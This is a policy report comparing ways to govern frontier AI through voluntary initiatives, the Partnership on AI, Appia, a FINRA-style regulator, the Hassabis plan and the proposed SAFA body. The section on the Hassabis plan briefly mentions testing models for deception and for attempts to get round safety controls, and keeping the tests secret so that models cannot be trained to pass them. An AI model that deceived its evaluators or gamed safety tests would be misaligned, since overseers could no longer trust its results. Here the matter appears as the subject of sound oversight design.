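MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began as a project at Harvard Law School, spent ten years studying whether multistakeholder initiatives protect human rights. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 international initiatives, mostly in farming, forestry, mining and consumer goods. Only one, the Global Network Initiative, deals specifically with technology. MSI Integrity read more than 1,500 pages of rules, interviewed hundreds of people and observed meetings. All 40 initiatives had a mixed governing body, an international standard and some means of checking whether members followed it.

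Nearly all the boards included both industry and civil society. But only 13 per cent of the initiatives that disclosed their boards' membership included people from the affected populations, such as farm workers, and they had a majority on no board. Charities usually spoke for them instead, but the charities had less money than the companies and needed company votes to pass any reform.

Of the 40 initiatives, 27 had a complaint procedure, but only seven of these disclosed the outcomes and only four published the number of complaints. Eighteen could discipline their members, and 11 of those named the members they had suspended or expelled. Most initiatives didn't require unannounced inspections.

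MSI Integrity concluded that multistakeholder initiatives are useful places for companies and campaigners to talk, learn and build trust, but have failed to protect people from abuse and should not replace public regulation. It wants governments to treat the existence of an initiative as a sign of a gap in the law.

The review has stronger evidence on the initiatives' design than on their effects. Reading a rulebook is enough to tell that a complaint procedure is poor, but finding out whether certification makes coffee pickers better off requires comparing them with similar pickers elsewhere. Only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect in the previous five years. The lack of such studies is a good reason to distrust the initiatives' claims of success, but it doesn't show that they achieved nothing. MSI Integrity had also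 decided by then to promote businesses that workers and communities own and run, so it had a preferred alternative to the initiatives.

### A failure and a success in clothing factories

In August 2012 a clothing factory in Karachi, Ali Enterprises, was certified under the standard of Social Accountability International, one of the 40 initiatives. About three weeks later a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by barred windows and locked exits. The Italian company that issued the certificate had relied on a local subcontractor's inspection. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but that doesn't explain how a building with locked exits had passed inspection.

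The collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people the following April, and clothing brands and trade unions then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The two sides had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee. Its inspectors, whom the brands paid and the factories couldn't choose, published their reports on more than 1,600 factories. Brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. By 2018 the factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards the inspectors had found.

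Companies paid for the inspections under both schemes, so the source of the money doesn't explain the difference. The Accord was a contract that let unions take a brand to binding arbitration. They did so twice, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million towards repairs. But workers at Ali Enterprises could not have enforced the certificate. MSI Integrity favours schemes that workers design and can legally enforce, and found that the 40 initiatives had not adopted such enforcement.

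### What certification has done for forests

Forest certification is the most studied case, and the results are mixed. Companies that already manage their forests well are more likely to apply for a certificate, so researchers have to compare certified forests with uncertified ones that were similar to begin with.

In Mexico, Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter (2018) found no detectable effect of FSC certification on deforestation. But in Indonesian Borneo, Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak (2015) found that certification had reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, although certified forests also had more small clearings.

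Joeri Zwerts and colleagues (2024) set camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified. The cameras recorded mammals heavier than 100 kilograms, such as elephants, 2.7 times as often in the certified concessions. Certified companies have to control hunting, for example by closing old logging roads. The researchers had no counts from before certification, so some of the difference may predate it, but they paired each certified concession with a similar uncertified one nearby.

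Certification seems to bring the largest benefits when it requires something specific that companies would otherwise skip and that an inspector can easily check, such as closing a road. "Responsible" forestry and "safe" AI are much harder to inspect.

### ICANN and the power to remove a board

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, coordinates the internet's naming system and decides, for example, who runs ".org". Its income comes mostly from companies that sell domain names. Its rules bind those companies because they can't sell names without a contract that traces back to ICANN.

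Until 2016 ICANN did part of this work under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which gave one government a final check on it. Before the United States gave up that check, ICANN's participants insisted on a replacement. New bylaws gave powers to five groups representing the generic domains such as ".com", the managers of country domains such as ".uk", the regional registries of internet addresses, ordinary users, and governments.

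The groups that make up ICANN's Empowered Community can together reject ICANN's budget and block changes to its bylaws. They can also remove the entire board if four groups agree and no more than one objects. An independent panel can rule that ICANN has broken its own bylaws, and the groups can go to court in California to enforce their powers.

ICANN's stakeholder groups have never used their power to remove the board. This may be because the threat keeps directors careful, or because four such different groups would hardly ever agree. ICANN faced a different test in 2019, when the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs ".org" to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion. Charities that used ".org" addresses protested. ICANN refused its consent in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general had urged it to. The protests and the attorney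 general's legal power over ICANN, a Californian non-profit, probably did more to stop the sale than the new bylaws.

Companies that dislike ICANN's decisions can't easily do business without it. An AI initiative would have to get that advantage from governments or large customers.

### The Partnership on AI

Multi-year grants from companies, including Apple, which joined soon after the founders, paid for the early work of the Partnership on AI (PAI). According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. The board began with six of each, and Google and DeepMind shared a seat.

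If the directors decide by simple majority, either half of the board can block a proposal by voting together. But directors only approve PAI's strategy and admit new partners. They don't decide what its research concludes, which protects the staff from companies that dislike a finding but also prevents a charity from using its seat to insist on a recommendation.

Companies supplied 53 per cent of PAI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy the other 47 per cent, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Companies' main contributions go towards general costs, so that a funder can't attach conditions to a particular project, but companies can still stop giving. Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its tax return for 2024, shows a budget of less than $10 million a year. If a technology company left, it would barely notice the saving, but PAI might have to lay off staff.

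The Partnership on AI (PAI) now has about 140 partners, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or xAI. In 2025 it published guidance on involving affected people in AI development and on collecting demographic data. It also published a report on how developers document their models, which the US standards agency NIST cited, and finished collecting case studies from 18 organisations that support its framework for AI-generated media. According to PAI, the BBC's research director, Jatin Aythora, took over as chair from an Apple executive in 2026.

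Guidance from the Partnership on AI (PAI) is not binding, and a partner that ignores it can remain a partner. PAI therefore mostly advises, and it needs little authorisation to do so. The complaints about PAI concern what civil society gets in return for taking part.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights (Access Now's *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*). It resigned in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society's role was shrinking and that PAI had not changed its member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, and recognised that PAI could never agree to one because its members were so different.

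That last reason is less damaging to PAI than the others. A body that needs companies and campaigners to agree will rarely call for a ban on something the companies sell. The complaint about unchanged attitudes is more serious, because a forum like PAI is supposed to change how companies behave.

### Appia

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria for checking AI systems. Appia is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit best known for supporting open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) named 13 initial members, all businesses. They include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, manufacturers such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric, the AI insurer Armilla AI, and Nemko, which tests and certifies products.

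International standards and laws tend to state requirements in general terms. Appia's members will turn them into criteria that an assessor can test, in separate modules for each part of an AI system. If a hospital bought an emergency triage tool that runs on OpenAI's model, OpenAI would show that the model meets the criteria for models, the toolmaker would reuse that evidence and test only its own software, and the hospital would check how its staff use the tool. Appia calls this "evidence pass-through". It could avoid a lot of duplicated work, but a weak criterion for the model would affect every product built on it.

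The Appia Foundation describes its specifications as a way to make existing rules work, not as another set of rules, and says that meeting them has no legal status in itself. But turning a general requirement into a testable criterion can involve a value choice, as when a committee decides how large a gap between men and women a hiring tool may produce. Appia also expects that some of its specifications may later become standards.

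Appia's members write its specifications in working groups open to every member. A steering committee settles wider questions, such as whether Appia will develop its own assessment schemes. Membership has steering, general and contributor tiers, and newcomers can join the last two. Appia's public guide for prospective members doesn't list each tier's votes or fees. Linux Foundation projects usually rely on membership fees.

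Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society. Board members could advise but not vote, so Appia is for now an industry consortium, not a multistakeholder initiative. It would still have a wider membership than the Frontier Model Forum, which only companies that develop frontier models can join. Appia's members range from chip designers to a payments company and have different interests. Some would gain directly if customers demanded proof of conformity. Nemko Digital (2026), which helps clients prepare for audits and earn trust marks, told them that the specifications would strengthen every area of its work.

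Outsiders may join too late to change much. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) set out a five-phase plan for standard-setting bodies, with certification third and broader participation fifth. Google's philanthropic arm paid for the report, and one of its authors worked for Armilla AI, which later helped to found Appia. In its appeal to new members, Appia stresses that those who join early can influence the criteria while they are still being developed. Patients' groups and trade unions would gain the same influence by joining early, but they can't yet take part.

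Governments may eventually force private rule-makers to accept public oversight. Accountants' associations from ten countries set up the International Accounting Standards Board, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. Critics objected that it had no non-commercial members, and it was eventually placed under a monitoring board controlled by governments. Daugirdas uses this example in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* to argue that states can always reassert their authority over private rule-makers. But most of the adoption came before the oversight. If regulators start to accept Appia's specifications as proof that a company has obeyed the law, they could make public votes on the steering committee a condition from the start.

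| | Partnership on AI | Appia |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Its founders | Its founding members and the Linux Foundation |
| Who pays? | Companies and foundations, in nearly equal shares | Its members |
| Who decides? | Staff on the content, and a board with equal company and non-profit seats on strategy | Members in working groups, and a steering committee |
| What is public? | Reports, partners, funders and tax returns | The specifications, which are free to use |
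| Who can overturn a decision? | Its own board | Its own members, though regulators can refuse to recognise the result |
| What makes it bind? | Nothing | Contracts, insurers or regulators, if they come to require it |

### Credibility without power

Critics of these initiatives argue that charities give them credibility and get no power in return. The Partnership on AI (PAI) lists the American Civil Liberties Union and UNICEF as partners, which makes its guidance look widely supported, but readers can't tell which partners agreed with a particular recommendation. In 2020, VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* reported that PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

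Taking part also requires more resources than it seems to. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI lists eight bodies besides Appia that it takes part in, all of which work on AI or technical standards. A charity with one technology specialist might manage to take part in two. MSI Integrity found that slow procedures use up campaigners' limited resources, which benefits any member that opposes change.

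Defenders reply that member charities learn things that outsiders don't and can object before a company has committed itself. Even in its resignation letter, Access Now said it had learned from its conversations with other members. Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that PAI worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. Membership can also produce public evidence, such as Google's case study for the AI-generated media framework.

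Quiet influence is hard to prove, because a company that drops a plan after a private objection has little reason to announce it. The defenders' claim is therefore difficult to refute, but outsiders also have little reason to believe it. Access Now's experience is better evidence, since it was a member for a year and saw no change, though other members may have had more success.

A charity's influence depends partly on how much its departure would harm the initiative. The FSC's label is valuable only if buyers believe that environmental groups support it, so the FSC lost support it needed when Greenpeace International left in 2018, saying that the FSC was not reliably protecting forests. Far fewer customers know or care who belongs to PAI, so a charity's departure would probably harm it less.

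Even a charity with a veto would not give an AI body democratic authorisation, because the charity answers to its own members and donors. According to Daugirdas, developing countries have complained that some campaign groups, especially from rich countries, had a stronger voice at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank than many smaller developing states. A charity on an AI body may similarly know a lot about privacy in Europe but very little about what Kenyans want from AI.

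PAI and Appia could ease the credibility problem at little expense by naming the organisations that worked on each document and printing any objections beside it, as many courts do with dissenting judgments. Companies could then no longer use a charity's name to support a document the charity had opposed, and the charity could show its supporters which arguments it had won.

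## Industry-funded regulators on the model of financial self-regulation

Demis Hassabis and SAFA's planners took FINRA, an industry-funded regulator, as their model. A stockbroker that ignores FINRA can lose its business, whereas a company faces no penalty for ignoring the Partnership on AI's guidance. Most of FINRA's power comes from Congress and from its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

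### How FINRA governs a broker

In 1938 Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act to let associations of brokers register with the SEC and police their own members. FINRA took over this role in 2007, when the existing association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

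Suppose a new firm called Harbour Securities wants to sell shares to the public as a broker. The Securities Exchange Act requires it to register with the SEC and, in nearly every case, to join FINRA, the only general brokers' association registered with the SEC. Harbour's salespeople have to pass FINRA's exams. Harbour pays an annual charge based on its gross income, plus smaller charges for each salesperson and on certain trades. It can complain about the fees, but it must pay them to stay in business.

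Member firms of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) elect seven of its governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large ones. The board appoints most of the others, and FINRA's by-laws require more governors from outside the industry than from inside it.

FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Substantial rules need the SEC's approval, which it may give only if they are consistent with the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC can also delete or rewrite FINRA's existing rules.

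If FINRA's examiners find that Harbour has overcharged pensioners, Harbour will probably settle, as most firms do. If it contests the charges, a panel hears the case, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine, suspend or expel Harbour. Harbour can appeal first to a second panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

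FINRA depends on compulsory membership even to collect its fines. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not sue a former member, Fiero Brothers, to collect an unpaid $1 million fine. Firms pay their fines to keep trading, so a firm that has left the industry has little reason to pay.

### What a copy would lack

A few AI developers could now reproduce much of this by contract. They could agree to pay fees, give outsiders most of the board seats, adopt a rulebook and accept fines. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and only until it ended.

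| Feature of FINRA | Where it comes from | What a private copy could have |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Securities Exchange Act | Members who are free to leave |
| Fees that firms can't escape | The Act, through compulsory membership | Contributions that last as long as the contract |
| Public comment and approval of rules | The Act and the SEC | Consultation, if the body chooses to hold one |
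| Appeal to an agency and the courts | The Act | Arbitration, normally open only to the members |
| Protection from many antitrust claims | Court rulings that rely on the SEC's supervision | None |
| A majority of outsiders on the board | FINRA's by-laws, which the SEC reviews | The same, unless the founders can change it back |

The most important difference between FINRA and a private AI body is that FINRA membership is compulsory for brokerages that deal with the public. A brokerage expelled by FINRA has to stop doing so. A developer expelled by a private AI body could release its next model the same day and would no longer pay the membership fee. Cloud providers and insurers could make expulsion hurt by refusing to deal with non-members, but the body would then have power over developers that never joined, with no agency like the SEC to correct its decisions.

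### FINRA's enforcement record

FINRA's legal powers don't guarantee that it uses them well. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used its public records to study about 1.2 million financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, such as a customer dispute that ended in a settlement or an award. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of them found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again.

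FINRA has also let brokers ask arbitrators to delete complaints from the public database. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) found that about 70 per cent of the requests they studied succeeded, and that brokers whose requests succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023.

Some critics think FINRA is too lenient with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that whistleblowers accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it labelled none in the first year. SLCG counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring or defend securities cases, so it isn't neutral, but it based its count on public records that others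 can check.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to meet their obligations. FINRA's largest penalty, about $70 million in fines and compensation from the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was roughly 7 per cent of the company's revenue for the previous year.

Weak enforcement does not establish that FINRA is captured, because a shortage of staff or evidence could also explain it. The closest comparison with a publicly funded system favours FINRA. In 2011 the SEC examined about 8 per cent of investment advisers, which it supervises directly, whereas the SEC and FINRA together examined more than half of all brokers. Industry fees paid for FINRA's examinations, which Congress had not funded.

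An AI body would differ from FINRA in ways that make the same problems worse. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one firm's fees would barely affect its budget. A body whose three founders shared its costs equally would lose a third of its income by expelling one of them. Researchers can also measure FINRA's failures because brokers harm customers often enough to produce statistics. An AI body might look successful for years because nothing had gone badly wrong yet.

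### How much power Congress can give to a private body

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts let Congress give private bodies a role in governing only if a public agency stays in charge. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Judges have recently applied the doctrine more strictly.

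Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, raised its fee for some accounts to $5,000 a month, and in 2022 a FINRA panel ordered its expulsion. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of breaking a related order and began a faster procedure that could have expelled it before the SEC reviewed the case. Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling it until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed. The court held that Alpine would probably win its argument on this point, since an expelled firm could be out of business before the SEC reached a decision.

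The Supreme Court declined to hear *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* in June 2025, which left the lower court's ruling in place. That ruling was only preliminary, so it did not settle whether FINRA's structure is constitutional. FINRA can still write rules, hold hearings and fine its members.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The racing industry funds the Authority. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the Act unconstitutional because the FTC had too little control over the rules. As Judge Duncan recounted in a later opinion, Congress responded by letting the FTC repeal, add to or change the rules.

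That fixed the rule-making problem, but in 2024 the same court struck down the enforcement provisions. The Authority could investigate, search premises and levy fines, and the FTC reviewed its decisions only afterwards. The Racing Biz's *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA* reports that the court called this "a radical delegation". The SEC has more control over FINRA than the FTC had over the Authority, since it can bring its own cases against brokers and take enforcement duties away from FINRA.

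The Supreme Court sent the racing cases back to the lower courts in June 2025, after upholding a telecommunications fund in which a private administrator made recommendations but a federal agency kept the final decision. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded that the telecommunications ruling did not affect its earlier decision and reissued it. Other appeals courts had upheld the Act. In July 2026 the law firm FBT Gibbons described a continuing split among the courts and expected the Act to return to the Supreme Court (*Off to the Races*).

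People in racing can still complain to the FTC, which supervises the Authority. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the Kentucky Derby's owner sent the FTC a four-page letter in September asking it to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls. A developer that SAFA treated unfairly would have no such supervisor.

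If Congress gave an AI body legal force, these cases suggest that a public agency would need to approve its rules, review its most damaging penalties before they took effect and be able to take over enforcement. Reviewing penalties in advance is awkward for AI. FINRA can wait for the SEC before it expels a broker, though customers may lose money in the meantime. But a dangerous model might already be in use by the time an agency allowed an AI body to hold it back. Congress could avoid this by requiring developers to hold the model back during the review and giving the agency a short deadline. It is unclear how courts would view such a delay.

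The doctrine limits only government power. SAFA's founders plan for it to rely on members' consent, so it would raise no constitutional question of this kind, but it would also lack the power that makes FINRA effective.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Hassabis plan

Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum helped create a research fund of more than $10 million, partly with money from philanthropists. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats in their models. But the Forum can't delay a release or fine a member.

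Hassabis proposed a body with much more influence on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested that the United States set up a standards body as a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight. The plan would work in this order:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A developer whose model passes the thresholds becomes a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it publishes its models. Less capable models are exempt.
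2. The developer voluntarily shares each new frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety controls. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. At first the body designs its tests with the developers. Later it builds its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
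5. Once the tests have proved effective, passing them becomes a condition of release in the American market.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said it was time for a more "systematic" approach. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". According to Kahn, even David Sacks, who has generally opposed licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation.

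The plan doesn't specify who decides whether the tests have proved effective. If the body's board decides, and developers hold many of the seats, the industry can influence when the rules become binding. Hassabis says the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, but doesn't say how many seats they should have. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary testing but, as quoted by Kahn, demands "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

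Reliability standards in the American electricity industry were also mostly voluntary at first. Power companies set up a reliability council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), after a large blackout in 1965. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and the official investigation found that companies had violated the council's standards. Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005, and the first took effect in 2007. Voluntary rules can therefore become binding while the industry keeps funding the regulator, but in this case the change took almost 40 years and a second large blackout.

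Congress wouldn't have to choose the SEC to supervise an AI body, and could give the job to the agency that knows most about AI. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. But the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises NERC, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the futures industry's equivalent of FINRA.

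### SAFA

SAFA took shape after the draft order for a federally supervised body stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a joint body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. Neither this encouragement nor Trump's endorsement of the accord amounts to delegation.

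SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. For example, if developers have promised to protect their models from theft, SAFA could specify who may access the files and how often an outsider should check.

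The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, and some members thought the centre lacked the resources to do enough. SAFA could add useful tests, but if it replaced the centre's work, a body that answers to developers would take over a job that public officials now do.

The group considered a politically mixed list of possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and investor David Friedberg. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation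 non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's centre. The group had not contacted everyone on the list.

Well-known leaders might make SAFA more trusted, but the rules on appointment and dismissal matter more. A respected chief executive whom the founders can dismiss can resign in protest but can't overrule them. FINRA's governors are also less exposed to pressure from any one company, because no single broker pays a large share of the budget.

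SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, though they could be included later if they build more capable models. Some people in the industry feared that the arrangement would create a barrier to entry. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was concerned instead that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to appear to be responding to a danger.

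In late September Stan reported that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out. No launch had been reported by early December 2026, but the companies' target was the end of the year or early 2027.

| | FINRA | Hassabis plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Congress and the SEC | Nobody yet, though the United States would set it up | The three founding companies |
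| Who pays? | Brokers, which have to belong | Mostly industry, with no stated duty to pay | Not announced, but probably the founders |
| Who decides? | A board with a majority of outsiders, and the SEC on rules | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | The founders' working group for now |
| What is published? | Rules, brokers' disciplinary records and many decisions | Technical details from developers, but the plan doesn't say which test results | Not announced |
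| Who can overturn a decision? | The SEC, then the federal courts | Not specified, though the plan includes federal oversight | Nobody outside, on the present plan |
| What makes it bind? | Federal law | Nothing at first, then a condition of release | Not announced |

### Money from outside the industry

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy identify five questions that a FINRA for AI would have to settle.

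- **Independence.** Companies would pay for their own evaluators, much as companies paid the agencies that rated their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of outsiders helps only if those outsiders don't acquire interests of their own in the industry.
- **National security.** The body would have early access to every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies. Too much secrecy could turn it into an arm of the intelligence services, but if it avoided sensitive tests, the country might learn of a dangerous ability from an enemy.
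- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments would hesitate to accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. The public wouldn't trust one that tested only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
- **Access and talent.** Developers now decide, release by release, what outsiders may examine. Most people who know how to test the best models work for the companies.
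- **Measurement.** Nobody has a settled science of testing frontier models, and a model can change after it passes.

They answer the first question by splitting the work. Only funders outside the AI industry should pay for writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a non-profit such as the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

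The split is affordable. Forty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which foundations or Congress could pay, while companies covered the much larger bill for computing power. The split wouldn't remove the industry's influence, because the people writing the specifications would still need the developers' knowledge. CEN and CENELEC's experts have the same problem. A foundation or government that funds the work may also want a particular result.

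Nguyen and colleagues also propose multiyear agreements that link each company's funding with access to its models, including unreleased ones. A company that disliked a finding couldn't quietly withdraw its funding or access. This is probably the closest a contract can come to FINRA's compulsory membership, although a company could still decline to renew.

The proposal would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, and protect the budget for studying effects on rights. This would give some representation to people who are affected by the rules but never agreed to them. A British official on the board would at least answer to elected ministers, but the reserved seats would have little influence if industry members could outvote them on everything.

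### Is control by the White House worse?

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the usual remedy, a supervising agency, would put AI under the president's personal control. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the president could fire a federal trade commissioner over policy despite a law limiting such removals. Gadinis concludes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. A FINRA for AI that reported to a Treasury official would also answer to the White House.

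He adds that developers already have many of the procedures they need. They publish safety frameworks, and Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once led the company to refuse to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But outsiders lack independent confirmation that these procedures were followed, so Gadinis wants a written standard for developers and auditors to check compliance with it.

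One proposed model for an AI regulator is the International Accounting Standards Board. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, the board separated from the industry that funded it, and its members became full-time and gave up their jobs at firms. In 2009, governments placed it under a monitoring board that can veto appointments but not standards. An AI board with this structure would limit the influence of both the developers and the White House.

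The events of 2026 give his worry some support. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, describes how the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, three days after their launch. Anthropic had to cut off access for everyone. The company said the order didn't explain the security concern in detail, and outsiders had no way to check. There were real reasons to worry about models that could help with cyberattacks, but the government had published no standard for judging its decision.

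Gadinis's history also supports the opposing view. The accountants reformed their board because the SEC refused to recognise its rules until they did. In the United States, companies must follow the national accounting board's standards because the SEC recognises them, and since 2002 federal law has required public companies to fund that board. A private AI board would need similar backing from the government, which Gadinis wants to keep out.

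Another objection, a democratic one, is that if the president can't direct a board, the Americans who elect him can't direct it through him. Independence is a good reason to let such a board choose test methods, but a weaker reason to let it decide how much danger the public should accept.

Wilf-Townsend prefers a middle course, in which private organisations do the routine testing and a federal agency keeps the final check. Officials could grant licences for long periods and revoke them only through a formal process, so they couldn't abruptly dismiss an evaluator they found inconvenient. But he warns that a badly designed system of this kind could be worse than a well-structured agency.

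Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, objects to leaving AI safety to industry. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he stresses the need to make AI laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. He and Blair Levin had earlier proposed a supervised process for developing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuing oversight of compliance in their Brookings article *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). They warned that without common, enforceable standards, some companies would cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences.

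Wheeler's objection applies more to SAFA, which has no public supervisor, than to Gadinis's proposal, since Gadinis also rejects self-regulation without outside checks. Wheeler and Gadinis disagree about who should supervise. Wheeler's approach provides more public accountability, but since *Slaughter* it depends much more on who is president.

### When competitors agree on safety

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and weigh the harms and benefits of others. They would probably weigh an agreement to use a common test for whether a model helps people make pathogens, since buyers gain from knowing which products are safe. An agreement to release models more slowly is much riskier legally, because it limits what competitors sell.

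Such an agreement can be unlawful even if it is well intended. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry decide for itself that competition is harmful.

Companies can also use standards to keep rivals out. In the 1980s American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The proposal to approve them failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code.

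FINRA can make rules that would raise antitrust concerns in other industries because courts have read the securities laws as limiting antitrust claims where the SEC supervises. SAFA would have no equivalent protection. The White House's request that the companies agree among themselves probably wouldn't provide it, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't defend a price agreement on the grounds that officials had knowingly tolerated it.

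The Straits Times reported that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's 12 September call for slower development. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

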